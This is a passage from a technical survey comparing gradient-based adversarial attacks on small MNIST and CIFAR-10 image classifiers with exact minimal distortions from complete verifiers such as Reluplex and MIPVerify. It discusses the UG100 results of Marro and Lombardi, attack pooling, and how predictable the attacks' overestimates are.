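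The attack proof uses networks that nobody would expect training on photographs to produce. To switch sharply at 0.5, they use the function $\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\mu)\big)/\mu$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to $\mu$. Here $\mu$ is no larger than the smallest difference between two inputs that the image format can store. The output is flat nearly everywhere else, so a gradient attack has almost no slope to follow.

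*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that networks can be hard to verify without depending on exact numerical coincidences that a little noise would destroy. The proof builds networks from formulas in which either some assignment satisfies all $m$ brackets or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The gap between the two cases grows in proportion to $m$ and outweighs the combined effect of the noise, which changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. So no complete verifier can have polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP problems efficiently. But the networks still come from formulas, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained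 networks are hard.

Theoretical results are more favorable to gradient attacks on networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, study random networks in which each layer is smaller than the one before. They show that for most of these networks, most inputs $x$ have an adversarial perturbation of $L_2$ size on the order of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for random two-layer networks. Neither result shows that the adversarial example found is the closest one.

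None of these theorems gives the error on trained networks, which are neither random nor built from formulas. Practical evidence suggests that trained networks are much easier than the worst case. Tjeng and colleagues could run their complete verifier on networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most units were stable near the images they tested.

### Polytopes and the wrong boundary

On trained networks, local geometry is the more useful explanation for an attack's error. All images that produce the same on/off pattern of ReLUs form a polytope, a flat-sided region defined by one linear inequality per ReLU. Within a polytope, the margin is affine (linear plus a constant), so its gradient is the same everywhere. The gradient can change abruptly at the border, where a ReLU switches.

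Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, use the fact that finding the nearest adversarial example is easy inside one polytope where the network is linear. Even under $L_2$, it takes only a convex quadratic program. The difficulty is the number of these regions, which grows at most like $n^d$ for a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units. With two inputs, 100 units create at most 5,051 regions, but an MNIST image has 784 inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that enumerating the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

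Searching only the polytope that contains the image is sometimes enough to find the exact minimal distortion. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that if the decision boundary is at least as close to the image as the polytope's edge is, the distance to that boundary is the exact minimum. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound, and the nearest adversarial example may lie in another polytope.

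The one-ReLU network from the previous section is an example of this. Its input, 0.5, lies in a polytope that ends at 0.45, and the nearer decision boundary, at 0.3, is beyond that edge. Gradient descent moves right, to the boundary at 0.9, and so overestimates the minimal distortion by 100%. Smaller steps don't help, since every step points the same way. DeepFool also goes straight to 0.9, because its linear approximation is exact between 0.5 and 0.9.

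The Carlini-Wagner attack also fails on this example. In one dimension it minimizes $|\delta|+c\max(m,0)$, and for any $c$ above 0.2 the global minimum is at 0.3, the nearest adversarial example. But moving left from 0.5 at first increases both the distance and the margin. Gradient descent stays at 0.5 if $c$ is below 0.4 and moves right if $c$ is above it, so no binary search over $c$ can find the solution at 0.3.

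Croce and Hein found it impractical to solve one polytope after another along the decision boundary, because the best point in a polytope usually lies where several of its sides meet, and the number of neighbouring polytopes there grows roughly exponentially. Their attack instead samples random points around the best adversarial examples found so far and solves the polytope that contains each point. It starts from DeepFool's result and checks at most about 1,500 polytopes per image.

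They tested it on two small MNIST networks, using the first 50 test images and exact $L_2$ distances from an MILP-style solver. L-BFGS, an older attack, is named after the optimizer it uses. The overestimates were:

| Attack | One hidden layer (50 units): mean | Maximum | Two hidden layers (50 and 15 units): mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.7% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
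| DeepFool | 12.3% | 60.6% | 14.3% | 59.5% |
| L-BFGS | 27.5% | 129.4% | 1.8% | 34.6% |

On the network with one hidden layer, the Carlini-Wagner attack was close to optimal for about 70% of the images, and a few of the rest had large errors. An attack that usually reaches the right polytope but occasionally ends up in a wrong one would produce this pattern. The experiment doesn't quite prove that explanation, because the polytope search also solves each region exactly, which removes other small errors, such as DeepFool's deliberate 2% lengthening of the perturbation.

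In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended the search to networks with over 2.5 million neurons. They found cases where PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool all greatly overestimated $L_2$ robustness, especially on networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. Exact distances cannot be computed at that size, so the true errors could be larger.

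### Basins of attraction and restarts

A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which an attack ends at that solution. In the one-ReLU example, the two basins meet at 0.45, so an attack goes left if it starts below that point and right if it starts above it.

BIM starts at the original input, 0.5, so with a budget of 0.25 it always moves right. It stops at 0.75, where the margin is still 0.375, and fails. PGD starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. The part of this interval below 0.45 has length 0.2 out of 0.5, so 40% of starts succeed. The chance that at least one of five independent starts succeeds is

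$$1-0.6^5\approx 0.92.$$

Starting from an input that already has another label can also work. The Brendel-Bethge attack does this, and if that input is 0.1, its binary search towards 0.5 leads directly to 0.3. An attack pool therefore gains more from attacks that start in different places than from several that all start at the original image.

Restarts are much less effective if many coordinates must all start in the correct basin. Suppose the label changes only if ten independent coordinates, each behaving like the one in the example, all start below 0.45. One random start then succeeds with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.01%, and five restarts raise this only to about 0.05%.

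This calculation is only an illustration, because pixels in real networks interact and basins don't split into independent coordinates. A small change to the assumption also reverses the result. If only one of the ten coordinates has to start below 0.45, a single start succeeds with probability $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. Theory doesn't establish which case a trained network resembles more, so the error has to be measured against exact distances.

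## Carlini-Wagner distances checked with an SMT solver

*Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured an attack's error on a trained network by running the Carlini-Wagner attack and then using Reluplex to search for closer adversarial examples. The 2018 revision, retitled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, kept the measured distances for the standard network but drew a further conclusion from them about how good gradient attacks are in general.

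### Ninety problems on one small network

The network has three hidden layers of 24 units each and about 20,000 weights, nearly all of which connect the 784 pixels to the first layer. It classifies 97% of MNIST digits correctly, which is modest for that dataset, but Reluplex could not have handled a much larger network. Carlini and colleagues picked ten test images arbitrarily and targeted each of the nine wrong labels, which gives 90 instances per norm. They used the $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ norms, although they describe the attack as originally built for $L_2$. They also repeated the experiments on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

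The table gives the results for the standard network. "Improvement" is the percentage by which the solver's distance is smaller than the attack's, averaged over instances. The paper reports results for the solved instances and for all 90 together, and the rows for the unsolved instances were derived by subtracting the solved instances from the total.

| Norm | Instances | Mean attack distance | Mean solver distance | Average improvement |
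|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 38 solved | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| $L_\infty$ | 52 unsolved | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1.9% |
| $L_\infty$ | All 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| $L_1$ | 6 solved | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| $L_1$ | 84 unsolved | 7.95 | 7.90 | 1.0% |
| $L_1$ | All 90 | 7.55 | 7.49 | 3.3% |

### Why the unsolved instances lower the average

The rows for all 90 instances make the attack look better than it is, because unsolved instances keep the last distance found. When Reluplex timed out before finding a closer adversarial example, the last distance was the attack's, so the instance added an improvement of zero to the average.

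This can happen even when the attack overestimates the minimum distance by a wide margin. Suppose the attack finds a distance of 0.060 and the true minimum is 0.050. The solver's first two queries, at 0.030 and 0.045, find no adversarial example. The third, at 0.0525, finds one closer than the attack's. The solver therefore has to complete two proofs that no adversarial example exists within those distances before it can record any improvement. If it times out during either proof, the table lists the 20% overestimate as 0%.

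The 1.9% for the unsolved $L_\infty$ instances therefore mostly reflects how far the solver got. Their true average could be 1.9% or higher. The 6.0% is the average over both the solved and unsolved instances, using the 1.9% for the unsolved ones.

Using only the solved instances avoids this problem but biases the sample toward nearby adversarial examples. The attack distances average 0.042 on the solved instances and 0.078 on the unsolved ones. Reluplex tends to finish when the adversarial example is close, since a smaller region usually has fewer unstable ReLUs. The 11.6% therefore describes only the solved instances, and the attack could be better or worse on the rest.

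Under $L_1$, the selection is so severe that Carlini and colleagues leave the standard network out of their conclusions. Reluplex solved six of the 90 instances, and the mean attack distance for those six is about a quarter of the mean for the others. If improvement is a percentage of the attack distance, it can't exceed 100% for any instance, so at least three of the six must have improved for the average to reach 34.9%. Large $L_1$ errors do occur on this network, but six instances are too few to show how common they are.

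### The different headline figures

The paper gives different figures for how close the attack comes to the minimum distortion. One passage puts it within 12%. The evaluation gives 11.6% under $L_\infty$ and 6.2% under $L_1$, the second for the adversarially trained network. The conclusion gives "within 6.6% to 13% of optimal".

The last two ranges are probably the same result with different denominators. An improvement of 11.6% means that the exact distance is 88.4% of the attack distance. Expressed as an overestimate, that is

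$$\frac{11.6}{100-11.6}\approx 13.1\%,$$

and the same conversion turns 6.2% into 6.6%. The match is close enough that it's hard to see where else the figures in the conclusion would come from.

Converting an average this way gives only a lower limit on the average overestimate. For example, if two instances have improvements of 0% and 40%, the average improvement is 20%, which converts to an overestimate of 25%. But the individual overestimates are 0% and 66.7%, which average 33.3%. This gap grows as the errors vary more between instances. On the 38 solved instances, the Carlini-Wagner attack therefore overestimates the minimum by at least 13% on average.

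The mean distances give a lower figure, since 0.042 is 10.5% above 0.038. Comparing means gives more weight to instances with large distances, and because of rounding, the actual difference could be anywhere from about 8% to 13%. The solver's tolerance of 0.001 also means that the true mean could be as low as 0.037, which would raise the 10.5% to 13.5%.

All of these figures are averages, and "within 12%" is easy to misread as a limit on the error for any one image.

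### A second comparison on smaller networks

Weng and colleagues provide another set of measurements in a paper about fast lower bounds on the minimal distance. To show how good those bounds are, they report them alongside exact $L_\infty$ distances from Reluplex and upper bounds from the Carlini-Wagner attack. The networks are MNIST classifiers with two or three layers and 20 units per hidden layer. Each reported mean covers 100 test images, and the target is the runner-up (the label the network ranks second), a random label or the least likely label. The attack ran for 3,000 iterations.

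They do not compute the attack's error, but it follows from the printed means:

| Network | Target | Exact distance | Attack distance | Overestimate | Reluplex time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Runner-up | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 5.8% | 134 s |
| Two layers | Random | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 3.8% | 38 s |
| Two layers | Least likely | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 4.5% | 360 s |
| Three layers | Runner-up | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 13.0% | 4.7 h |
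| Three layers | Random | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 18.9% | 11.6 h |
| Three layers | Least likely | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 7.3% | 12.6 h |

These overestimates are calculated from mean distances, so the comparable figure from Carlini and colleagues is 10.5%, not 11.6% or 13%. It falls between the results for the two-layer network and the two largest results for the three-layer one. Weng and colleagues call the attack's distances "very close" to the exact ones, which is fair for the two-layer network but generous for an error of 18.9%.

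In some ways this is the better experiment. It uses ten times as many images, and its exact means cover the whole sample, not just the instances that a solver finished. However, at 12.6 hours per image, the 100 images for a single row of the table take about 1,260 hours of computing time.

For every type of target, the error is larger on the three-layer network. The attack's mean $L_2$ error also rose with an extra hidden layer in Croce and Hein's experiment. Depth could plausibly increase the error, because extra layers allow the gradient to change in more complicated ways between the image and the boundary. But each experiment has only one network per depth, so differences in training could also produce this pattern.

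The lower bounds are much further from the exact distances than the attack distances are. The best certified bound in each row, from linear programming, is 31% to 48% of the exact distance. Tjeng and colleagues later solved the same networks by MILP, with the same images and target labels, and also found that the best $L_\infty$ lower bound was less than half the true minimum. On these networks, a value near the attack distance is a much better estimate of the minimum than the midpoint between the lower bound and the attack distance.

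### Bad cases and where they occur

The averages combine many small errors with a few large ones. Carlini and colleagues report that in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the best distance the attack found, which means the attack overestimated the minimum by 43% or 67%. Under $L_\infty$, at most 14 of the standard network's 38 solved instances can have improvements of 30% or more, because the improvements on all 38 add up to about 442 percentage points.

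When the attack did poorly on an image for one target label, it often did poorly for many of the other labels too. The clearest example is an image of the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, where the exact $L_\infty$ distances were between 21% and 47% below the attack's. At 47%, the attack distance was almost twice the minimum. The images on which the attack did poorly did not always need larger perturbations than the others, so a large attack distance isn't a reliable sign that the attack is far from the minimum.

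The averages are less certain than they would be with 38 independent instances, because all 90 instances come from ten images and the errors for one image tend to rise and fall together. Replacing one or two difficult digits with easy ones could noticeably change the 11.6%. The correlation also limits how much an attacker gains by trying all nine targets and keeping the nearest result, because the attempts often fail together.

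In the most extreme cases, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent first moved away from the true minimum for most targets, then settled in a worse local minimum. The same thing happens in the one-ReLU example. A shared starting point would explain the clustering, since every targeted attack on an image starts at the same point, with the same ReLUs active.

They tested this explanation by moving the image a small step towards the known minimum before starting the attack. Gradient descent then reached the true minimum much more often, so the attack can find the better solution but starts on the wrong side of a ridge. They add in the revised paper that small steps in random directions did not help significantly.

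The number of pixels is a likely reason. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so a random step typically moves the image only about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 1/28, as far towards (or away from) the minimum as a deliberate step of the same length. On these images the network seems to resemble the hard version of the restart problem, in which many coordinates must all start on the correct side. An attack can't use the deliberate step, because choosing it requires knowing where the minimum is.

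Larger random steps may do better. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) states that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on networks trained for robustness. Its attack restarts from points half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example found so far, which is a fairly large step. The two findings are compatible if the ridge is too wide for a small random step to cross.

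### Are first-order attacks "universal"?

The revised paper takes the small average gap as support for a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. First-order attacks rely only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input, and the conjecture is that no other such attack will find significantly better local maxima of the loss than PGD does. If this is true, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other first-order attacks.

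Their main evidence is that PGD runs on the same image end at similar losses, with no outliers even among 100,000 random starts. The runs reached distinct maxima, which lay about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, at angles close to 90 degrees.

Exact distances provide evidence here that restarts cannot, because restarts could all miss the same better solution, while a completed Reluplex proof rules one out. On the 38 solved instances, no attack can improve on the Carlini-Wagner distances by more than 11.6% on average, apart from the solver's tolerance. The inference is therefore sound for average distances on this small network.

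This evidence is weaker support for PGD in particular, because the attack that came close to the minimum was Carlini-Wagner. Weng and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner usually gives smaller $L_\infty$ distances than PGD, which should not happen regularly if PGD is as strong as any first-order attack at finding small distances. Their finding doesn't refute a conjecture about loss values, because Carlini-Wagner minimizes distance and not loss. However, a near-optimal result for one attack doesn't show that the other is near-optimal too.

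The individual bad cases are harder to classify. In these cases, much closer adversarial examples exist, and gradient descent reaches them from a slightly different start. Mądry and colleagues argue only that first-order methods have trouble finding isolated better maxima, and the failure of the random steps fits that view. However, the Brendel-Bethge attack, a gradient attack that starts from an image of another class, found much closer adversarial examples than Carlini-Wagner on an adversarially trained MNIST network. Solutions that are hard to find from the original image may therefore be easy to find from another starting point.

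Similar loss values also don't guarantee similar success at a fixed budget, because a slightly higher loss can change the label. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports Marius Mosbach's outside evaluation of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Running PGD for 100 steps without restarts lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%, so for roughly one image in 25, the single run had missed an adversarial example that PGD could find. The 52.9% figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of images probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

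## Attacks compared with exact distances on eighteen small networks

Reluplex proved only 38 $L_\infty$ minima on the standard network of Carlini and colleagues, all from the same ten images. With a faster solver and far more computing time, Marro and Lombardi proved the minimum in roughly 35,000 cases. They ran seven attacks on nine small networks per dataset, using 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 test images, and then computed the exact untargeted $L_\infty$ distances with MIPVerify, the MILP program of Tjeng and colleagues.

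Marro and Lombardi wanted these measurements for a defence they call Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every input the classifier receives and flags the input if the attack changes its label within a budget ε. Suppose an attacker moves an image $x$ across the decision boundary to $x'$, with a change no larger than ε. Then $x$ is an adversarial example for $x'$ within the same budget, so an exact check of $x'$ would flag it. An ordinary attack can miss it by overestimating the distance. But if the attack's distances were always 10% too high, dividing them by 1.1 would correct them. Marro and Lombardi therefore measured both the size of the error and how predictable it is.

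### The networks and the solver

| Architecture | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Parameters | Accuracy with standard training | Share of images solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1, fully connected | 100 | 79,510 | 95.9% | 82–100% |
| MNIST B | 1, convolutional | 256 | 2,674 | 89.6% | 75–86% |
| MNIST C | 1, convolutional | 288 | 3,098 | 90.7% | 86–97% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1, convolutional | 1,800 | 18,234 | 54.0% | 81–93% |
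| CIFAR-10 B | 1, convolutional | 980 | 11,330 | 55.8% | 56–82% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2, convolutional | 464 | 1,922 | 47.9% | 100% |

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions in the image, so a few weights can feed hundreds of ReLUs. That is why MNIST A has by far the most parameters and the fewest ReLUs.

Marro and Lombardi trained each architecture in three ways: on clean images, on PGD examples, and on PGD examples with an extra penalty that encourages stable ReLUs, followed by pruning of small weights. The ranges in the last column cover the three resulting networks.

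The seven attacks are BIM, PGD, FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Brendel-Bethge and uniform noise, a baseline that adds random values to the pixels. Each attack ran with "strong" settings, which prioritize finding close adversarial examples over speed, and again with "balanced" settings, which need less computation.

MIPVerify started from the smallest distance found by the attack pool. A two-minute trial run searched up to 5% beyond that distance. If it found no adversarial example, Marro and Lombardi extended the search, up to twice the distance. If it found one but didn't prove it minimal, a main run of up to two hours followed. The solver's absolute tolerance was 0.00001, a hundredth of the tolerance in the Reluplex experiments. The whole project, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, or five years on a single processor core.

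They removed images on which MIPVerify crashed for any network. They also left out the cases that the solver didn't finish, which averaged 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10.

### How close the attack pool comes

With the strong settings, the pool's mean distance is 4.09% above the mean exact distance on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. The comparable figure for the Carlini-Wagner attack in the Reluplex study is 10.5%.

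The pool's error is below 1/255, or one brightness level, in 79.8% of MNIST cases and 98.4% of CIFAR-10 cases. This criterion is easier to meet on CIFAR-10, where the distances are mostly shorter. For architecture A with standard training, the distances reach about 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.08 on MNIST. An attack that finds a distance of 0.0085 when the exact distance is 0.005 would overestimate it by 70%, but the error would still be less than one brightness level. The same effect appears with PGD, whose mean overestimate is larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST (19.4% against 11.0%), even though more of its distances fall within 1/255 of the minimum (77% against 52%).

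The pool's overestimate also varies between networks, from 1.5% to 8.8% across the nine MNIST networks and from 0.3% to 4.4% across the nine CIFAR-10 networks, partly because of how each network was trained. In Marro and Lombardi's figure of 4.09 ± 2.02%, the second number is the spread across networks, not a margin of error for the mean.

### The attacks one by one

The table gives the mean overestimate for each attack with the strong settings, and the pool's overestimate when that attack is missing.

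| Attack | MNIST: alone | MNIST: pool without it | CIFAR-10: alone | CIFAR-10: pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 4.35% | 20.0% | 2.21% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 4.26% | 19.4% | 2.50% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 4.65% | 10.7% | 3.83% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 6.76% | 509% | 2.54% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 4.33% | 6.1% | 4.02% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 4.09% | 31.8% | 2.21% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 4.09% | 1,207% | 2.21% |
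| All seven | 4.09% | | 2.21% | |

The BIM mean for CIFAR-10 makes the attack look better than it is, because it covers only the 92% of images for which BIM found an adversarial example.

DeepFool ranks fifth on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10, while BIM and PGD drop from the top of the list to the middle. One plausible reason is that BIM, PGD and FGSM work by raising the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Raising this loss doesn't always change the label. For example, an altered image that gets probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two rivals has a loss of 0.92, but its label hasn't changed. Another that gets 0.45 for the correct label, 0.50 for one rival and 0.05 for the other has a loss of only 0.80, but its label has changed. An attack that follows the loss moves towards the first image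 and so fails to change the label.

DeepFool avoids this problem by measuring the distance to each rival's boundary separately, and the penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack depends only on the strongest rival. Both attacks do better than PGD on CIFAR-10. Networks that get about half the images right probably often have several serious rivals for the top label, whereas networks on MNIST usually have at most one. Marro and Lombardi didn't test this explanation, and differences in the attacks' settings could also have contributed.

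### Why the pool beats its best member

On MNIST the best single attack is 10.9% too high and the pool only 4.1%. The pool keeps the smallest distance for each image separately, so it gains whenever attacks fail on different images. Take two images that both have an exact distance of 0.040:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Mean | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 15% |
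| Attack B | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 20% |
| Pool | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0% |

Attack B is worse on average but removes all the remaining error. Brendel-Bethge has a similar role on MNIST. It ranks only fourth by itself, but leaving it out raises the pool's overestimate from 4.09% to 6.76%, far more than leaving out any other attack, and lowers the share of cases within 1/255 from 79.8% to 64.5%. This fits the argument about basins of attraction, because Brendel-Bethge is the only gradient attack in the pool that starts on the other side of the decision boundary. BIM and PGD are almost the same algorithm, and dropping just one of them makes little difference.

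On CIFAR-10 the pool depends most on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. FGSM and uniform noise add nothing measurable on either dataset.

Marro and Lombardi also looked for the best small pools of attacks, judging them by predictability rather than mean error. Three attacks are enough to get most of the benefit of pooling. The pool of Brendel-Bethge, Carlini-Wagner and PGD overestimates the exact distance by 4.71% on MNIST, and the pool of Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and PGD overestimates it by 2.54% on CIFAR-10. With the balanced settings, DeepFool and Brendel-Bethge alone do as well on CIFAR-10, at 2.52%.

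### When more computation made things worse

The 509% excess for Brendel-Bethge on CIFAR-10 is large enough to need an explanation. With the balanced settings, which use less compute, the distances found by the same attack were only 51% too high.

The likely cause is the step size. The strong settings allow 5,000 steps of size 0.00001, and the balanced ones allow 200 steps of size 0.001. Both versions also multiply the step size by 0.75 after every 50 steps, so the later steps of the longer run add little distance, and the balanced version can travel almost seventy times as far in total. Since the attack starts far from the original image and has to move back toward it along the boundary, the strong version probably often stopped too early. On MNIST, where the strong settings kept the step size of 0.001, the strong and balanced results are nearly the same, 18.5% and 18.7%.

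Even so, the strong version of Brendel-Bethge came within one brightness level of the minimum in 43% of CIFAR-10 cases, so it still helps the pool a little despite being very far off in others.

BIM's failures on CIFAR-10 may have the same cause. Its strong settings also use 5,000 steps of 0.00001, so no pixel can change by more than 0.05, and BIM must fail on any image whose label doesn't change within that distance. With 200 steps of 0.001, it succeeded on every image.

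More computation usually helped individual attacks, though. Switching from the balanced to the strong settings reduced the Carlini-Wagner overestimate on CIFAR-10 from 17.4% to 10.7%, and the PGD overestimate on MNIST from 16.2% to 11.0%. The settings made little difference for the whole pool of attacks. The balanced pool overestimated distances by 4.65% on MNIST, slightly more than the strong pool, and by 2.04% on CIFAR-10, slightly less. Running all the balanced attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card.

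Marro and Lombardi found the strong settings after about three months of manual searching, and the distances from one attack, Brendel-Bethge, were still six times too high on average. Pooling the attacks hides this error because the others find smaller distances. Someone who ran only Brendel-Bethge on a network too large for exact distances could easily have mistaken the result for robustness.

A comparison of mean distances can also mislead when an attack doesn't succeed on every image. With more steps, the attack may find adversarial examples for the hardest images, and these examples tend to be far from the originals. The mean distance then goes up even though the attack has improved.

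### How predictable the error is

Marro and Lombardi measure predictability with $R^2$. They fit a straight line that relates the attack distance to the exact distance and calculate

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\hat d_i)^2}{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the exact distance for image $i$, $\hat d_i$ the value that the line predicts from the attack distance, and $\bar d$ the mean exact distance. A value of 1 means that the line predicts every exact distance perfectly, while 0 means that it does no better than guessing the mean each time. For the strong pool the average is 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

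An attack can have a high $R^2$ and still be inaccurate. One that always doubled the distance would have an $R^2$ of exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise overestimates the minimum by 1,207%, yet its $R^2$ is 0.910, nearly as high as Carlini-Wagner's 0.926. Noise has to be much larger than a well-aimed perturbation, but the factor appears to be fairly constant. $R^2$ also changes little when Brendel-Bethge is removed from the MNIST pool, falling only from 0.992 to 0.990 while the error increases by about two thirds.

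$R^2$ also depends on how much the distances vary. A value of 0.992 leaves 0.8% of the variance unexplained, so the typical prediction error is $\sqrt{0.008}$, or 9%, of the standard deviation of the distances. If that standard deviation is 0.02, the typical error is about 0.0018, which is 4% of an exact distance of 0.045 but 18% of a distance of 0.010. The predictions can therefore be poor for the images nearest the boundary, and these images mostly determine the result of a check with a small perturbation budget.

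### Correcting the distances

The simplest correction replaces the attack distance $a$ with the fitted line's value, $\alpha_1 a+\alpha_0$, where the two constants come from images with known exact distances. The corrected value is too high for some images and too low for others, so it is no longer an upper bound on the exact distance.

A corrected distance that is too low causes a false alarm, but one that is too high is worse for a defence, because the check may pass an input that an attacker could have manipulated. Marro and Lombardi therefore also try quantile regression, which chooses the line so that a given share of the exact distances lies below it. If that share is 1%, the corrected distance should be too high for only one image in a hundred.

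They tested this by fitting the line on four fifths of the images and checking it on the remaining fifth, repeating the process five times. The 1% line worked well. With the strong settings, an average of 0.9% to 1.2% of the new exact distances fell below it on each of the 18 networks. The balanced settings had one clear failure, a CIFAR-10 network where the share was 4.1%.

The 99% line was less reliable. On one MNIST network, only 90% of the exact distances were below it. This is probably because the attack pool's distances are exact or almost exact on many images, so many points lie very close to the line and a tiny shift moves many of them across it. The failure matters little because the attack distance is already an upper bound for every image.

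Each line behind these corrections comes from more than a thousand exact distances on the same network, and nobody can compute such distances for a network of practical size. One would have to take the constants from a smaller network, and the differences between the 18 networks suggest that they would often be wrong. Also, the 1% rate was measured on ordinary photographs and digits, so it doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker may have chosen because the attack pool does badly on them, which Counter-Attack has to check too.

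### Weighing the design

The exact solver starts its search from the distances the attacks found. When it solves a case, it proves that no adversarial example exists at any smaller distance. This proof holds wherever the search began, so the comparison is not circular. In the published comparisons, no pool found a distance below the solver's minimum.

The unsolved cases are a more serious concern, although much less so than in the Reluplex experiments. The CIFAR-10 average of 16.30% unsolved includes both architecture C, where the solver finished every case, and architecture B, where it left more than 40% unfinished on two of the three networks. If the pool's distances were 10% too high on all the unsolved CIFAR-10 cases, the overall figure would rise from 2.2% to about 3.5%. The unsolved cases could therefore change the result noticeably, but the pool would have to do very badly on them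 to change the overall conclusion.

The choice of networks probably matters more. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that balanced accuracy against MIPVerify's ability to finish. Networks that are easy to verify usually have few unstable ReLUs near the image, which also makes the attacks' linear approximations more accurate. The measured errors are therefore likely to be lower than on similar networks not chosen to suit the solver.

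The networks' depth supports the same conclusion. Five of the six architectures have one hidden layer, and the Carlini-Wagner error was larger on networks with an extra layer in earlier experiments by Weng and colleagues and by Croce and Hein. CIFAR-10 C, the only architecture here with two hidden layers, doesn't show a large increase. The pool's distances are between 2.1% and 3.1% too high on its three networks. But CIFAR-10 C has the fewest parameters of the six architectures, so it is weak evidence about deeper networks.

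The networks' low accuracy is another drawback, particularly on CIFAR-10, where they classify between 32% and 56% of the test images correctly. When a network gives several labels similar scores, its decision boundary tends to be close to the image, and a nearby boundary may be easier to find than a distant one.

The first 250 test images of each dataset were used only to choose the attack settings, so tuning gave the attacks no unfair advantage on the images used for the results. But three months of tuning is much more than an ordinary robustness evaluation gets. On MNIST, someone who runs PGD once with default settings should expect a result closer to PGD's 11% or 16% than to the pool's 4%, and quite possibly worse.

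### UG100 and later exact distances

*UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) contains the adversarial examples and distances from all seven attacks, as well as the solver's results, bounds and running times. Marro and Lombardi also published the networks, so anyone can run a new attack on the same images and compare its distances with the exact minimums without running the solver again. The bounds help even when the solver didn't find the exact minimum. For example, if the solver has ruled out adversarial examples within 0.020 and an attack finds one at 0.022, the attack's distance is at most 10% above the minimum.

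The largest later collection of near-exact distances comes from research on "robustness distributions", or how the minimal distance varies from image to image. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) studied 12 MNIST networks with standard training. They used 100 training and 100 test images for each network, leaving out any that it misclassified, which gave 2,301 image-network pairs. For each pair, they searched for the largest $L_\infty$ budget at which a complete verifier could still prove that the label doesn't change.

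Bosman and colleagues search over 200 budgets, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. They run two or more queries with different budgets at the same time, because an ordinary binary search would wait for each query to finish, and some queries take up to an hour and then time out. If the verifier proves the network robust at 0.2, the program stops the query at 0.1, which is no longer needed. Running two queries at once cut the average waiting time per image from 2.7 to 1.9 hours, though it used more processor time in total.

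In 97% of the 2,301 cases, this left one step of 0.002 between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest one with an adversarial example. That is precise enough for comparing networks but coarse for judging attacks. At a distance of 0.040, one step is 5% of the distance, which is more than the mean overestimate of the MNIST pool in UG100. Averaging over many images would reduce the problem. The collection is useful mainly because some of its networks have nine layers, so running attacks on them would help fill the biggest gap in UG100.

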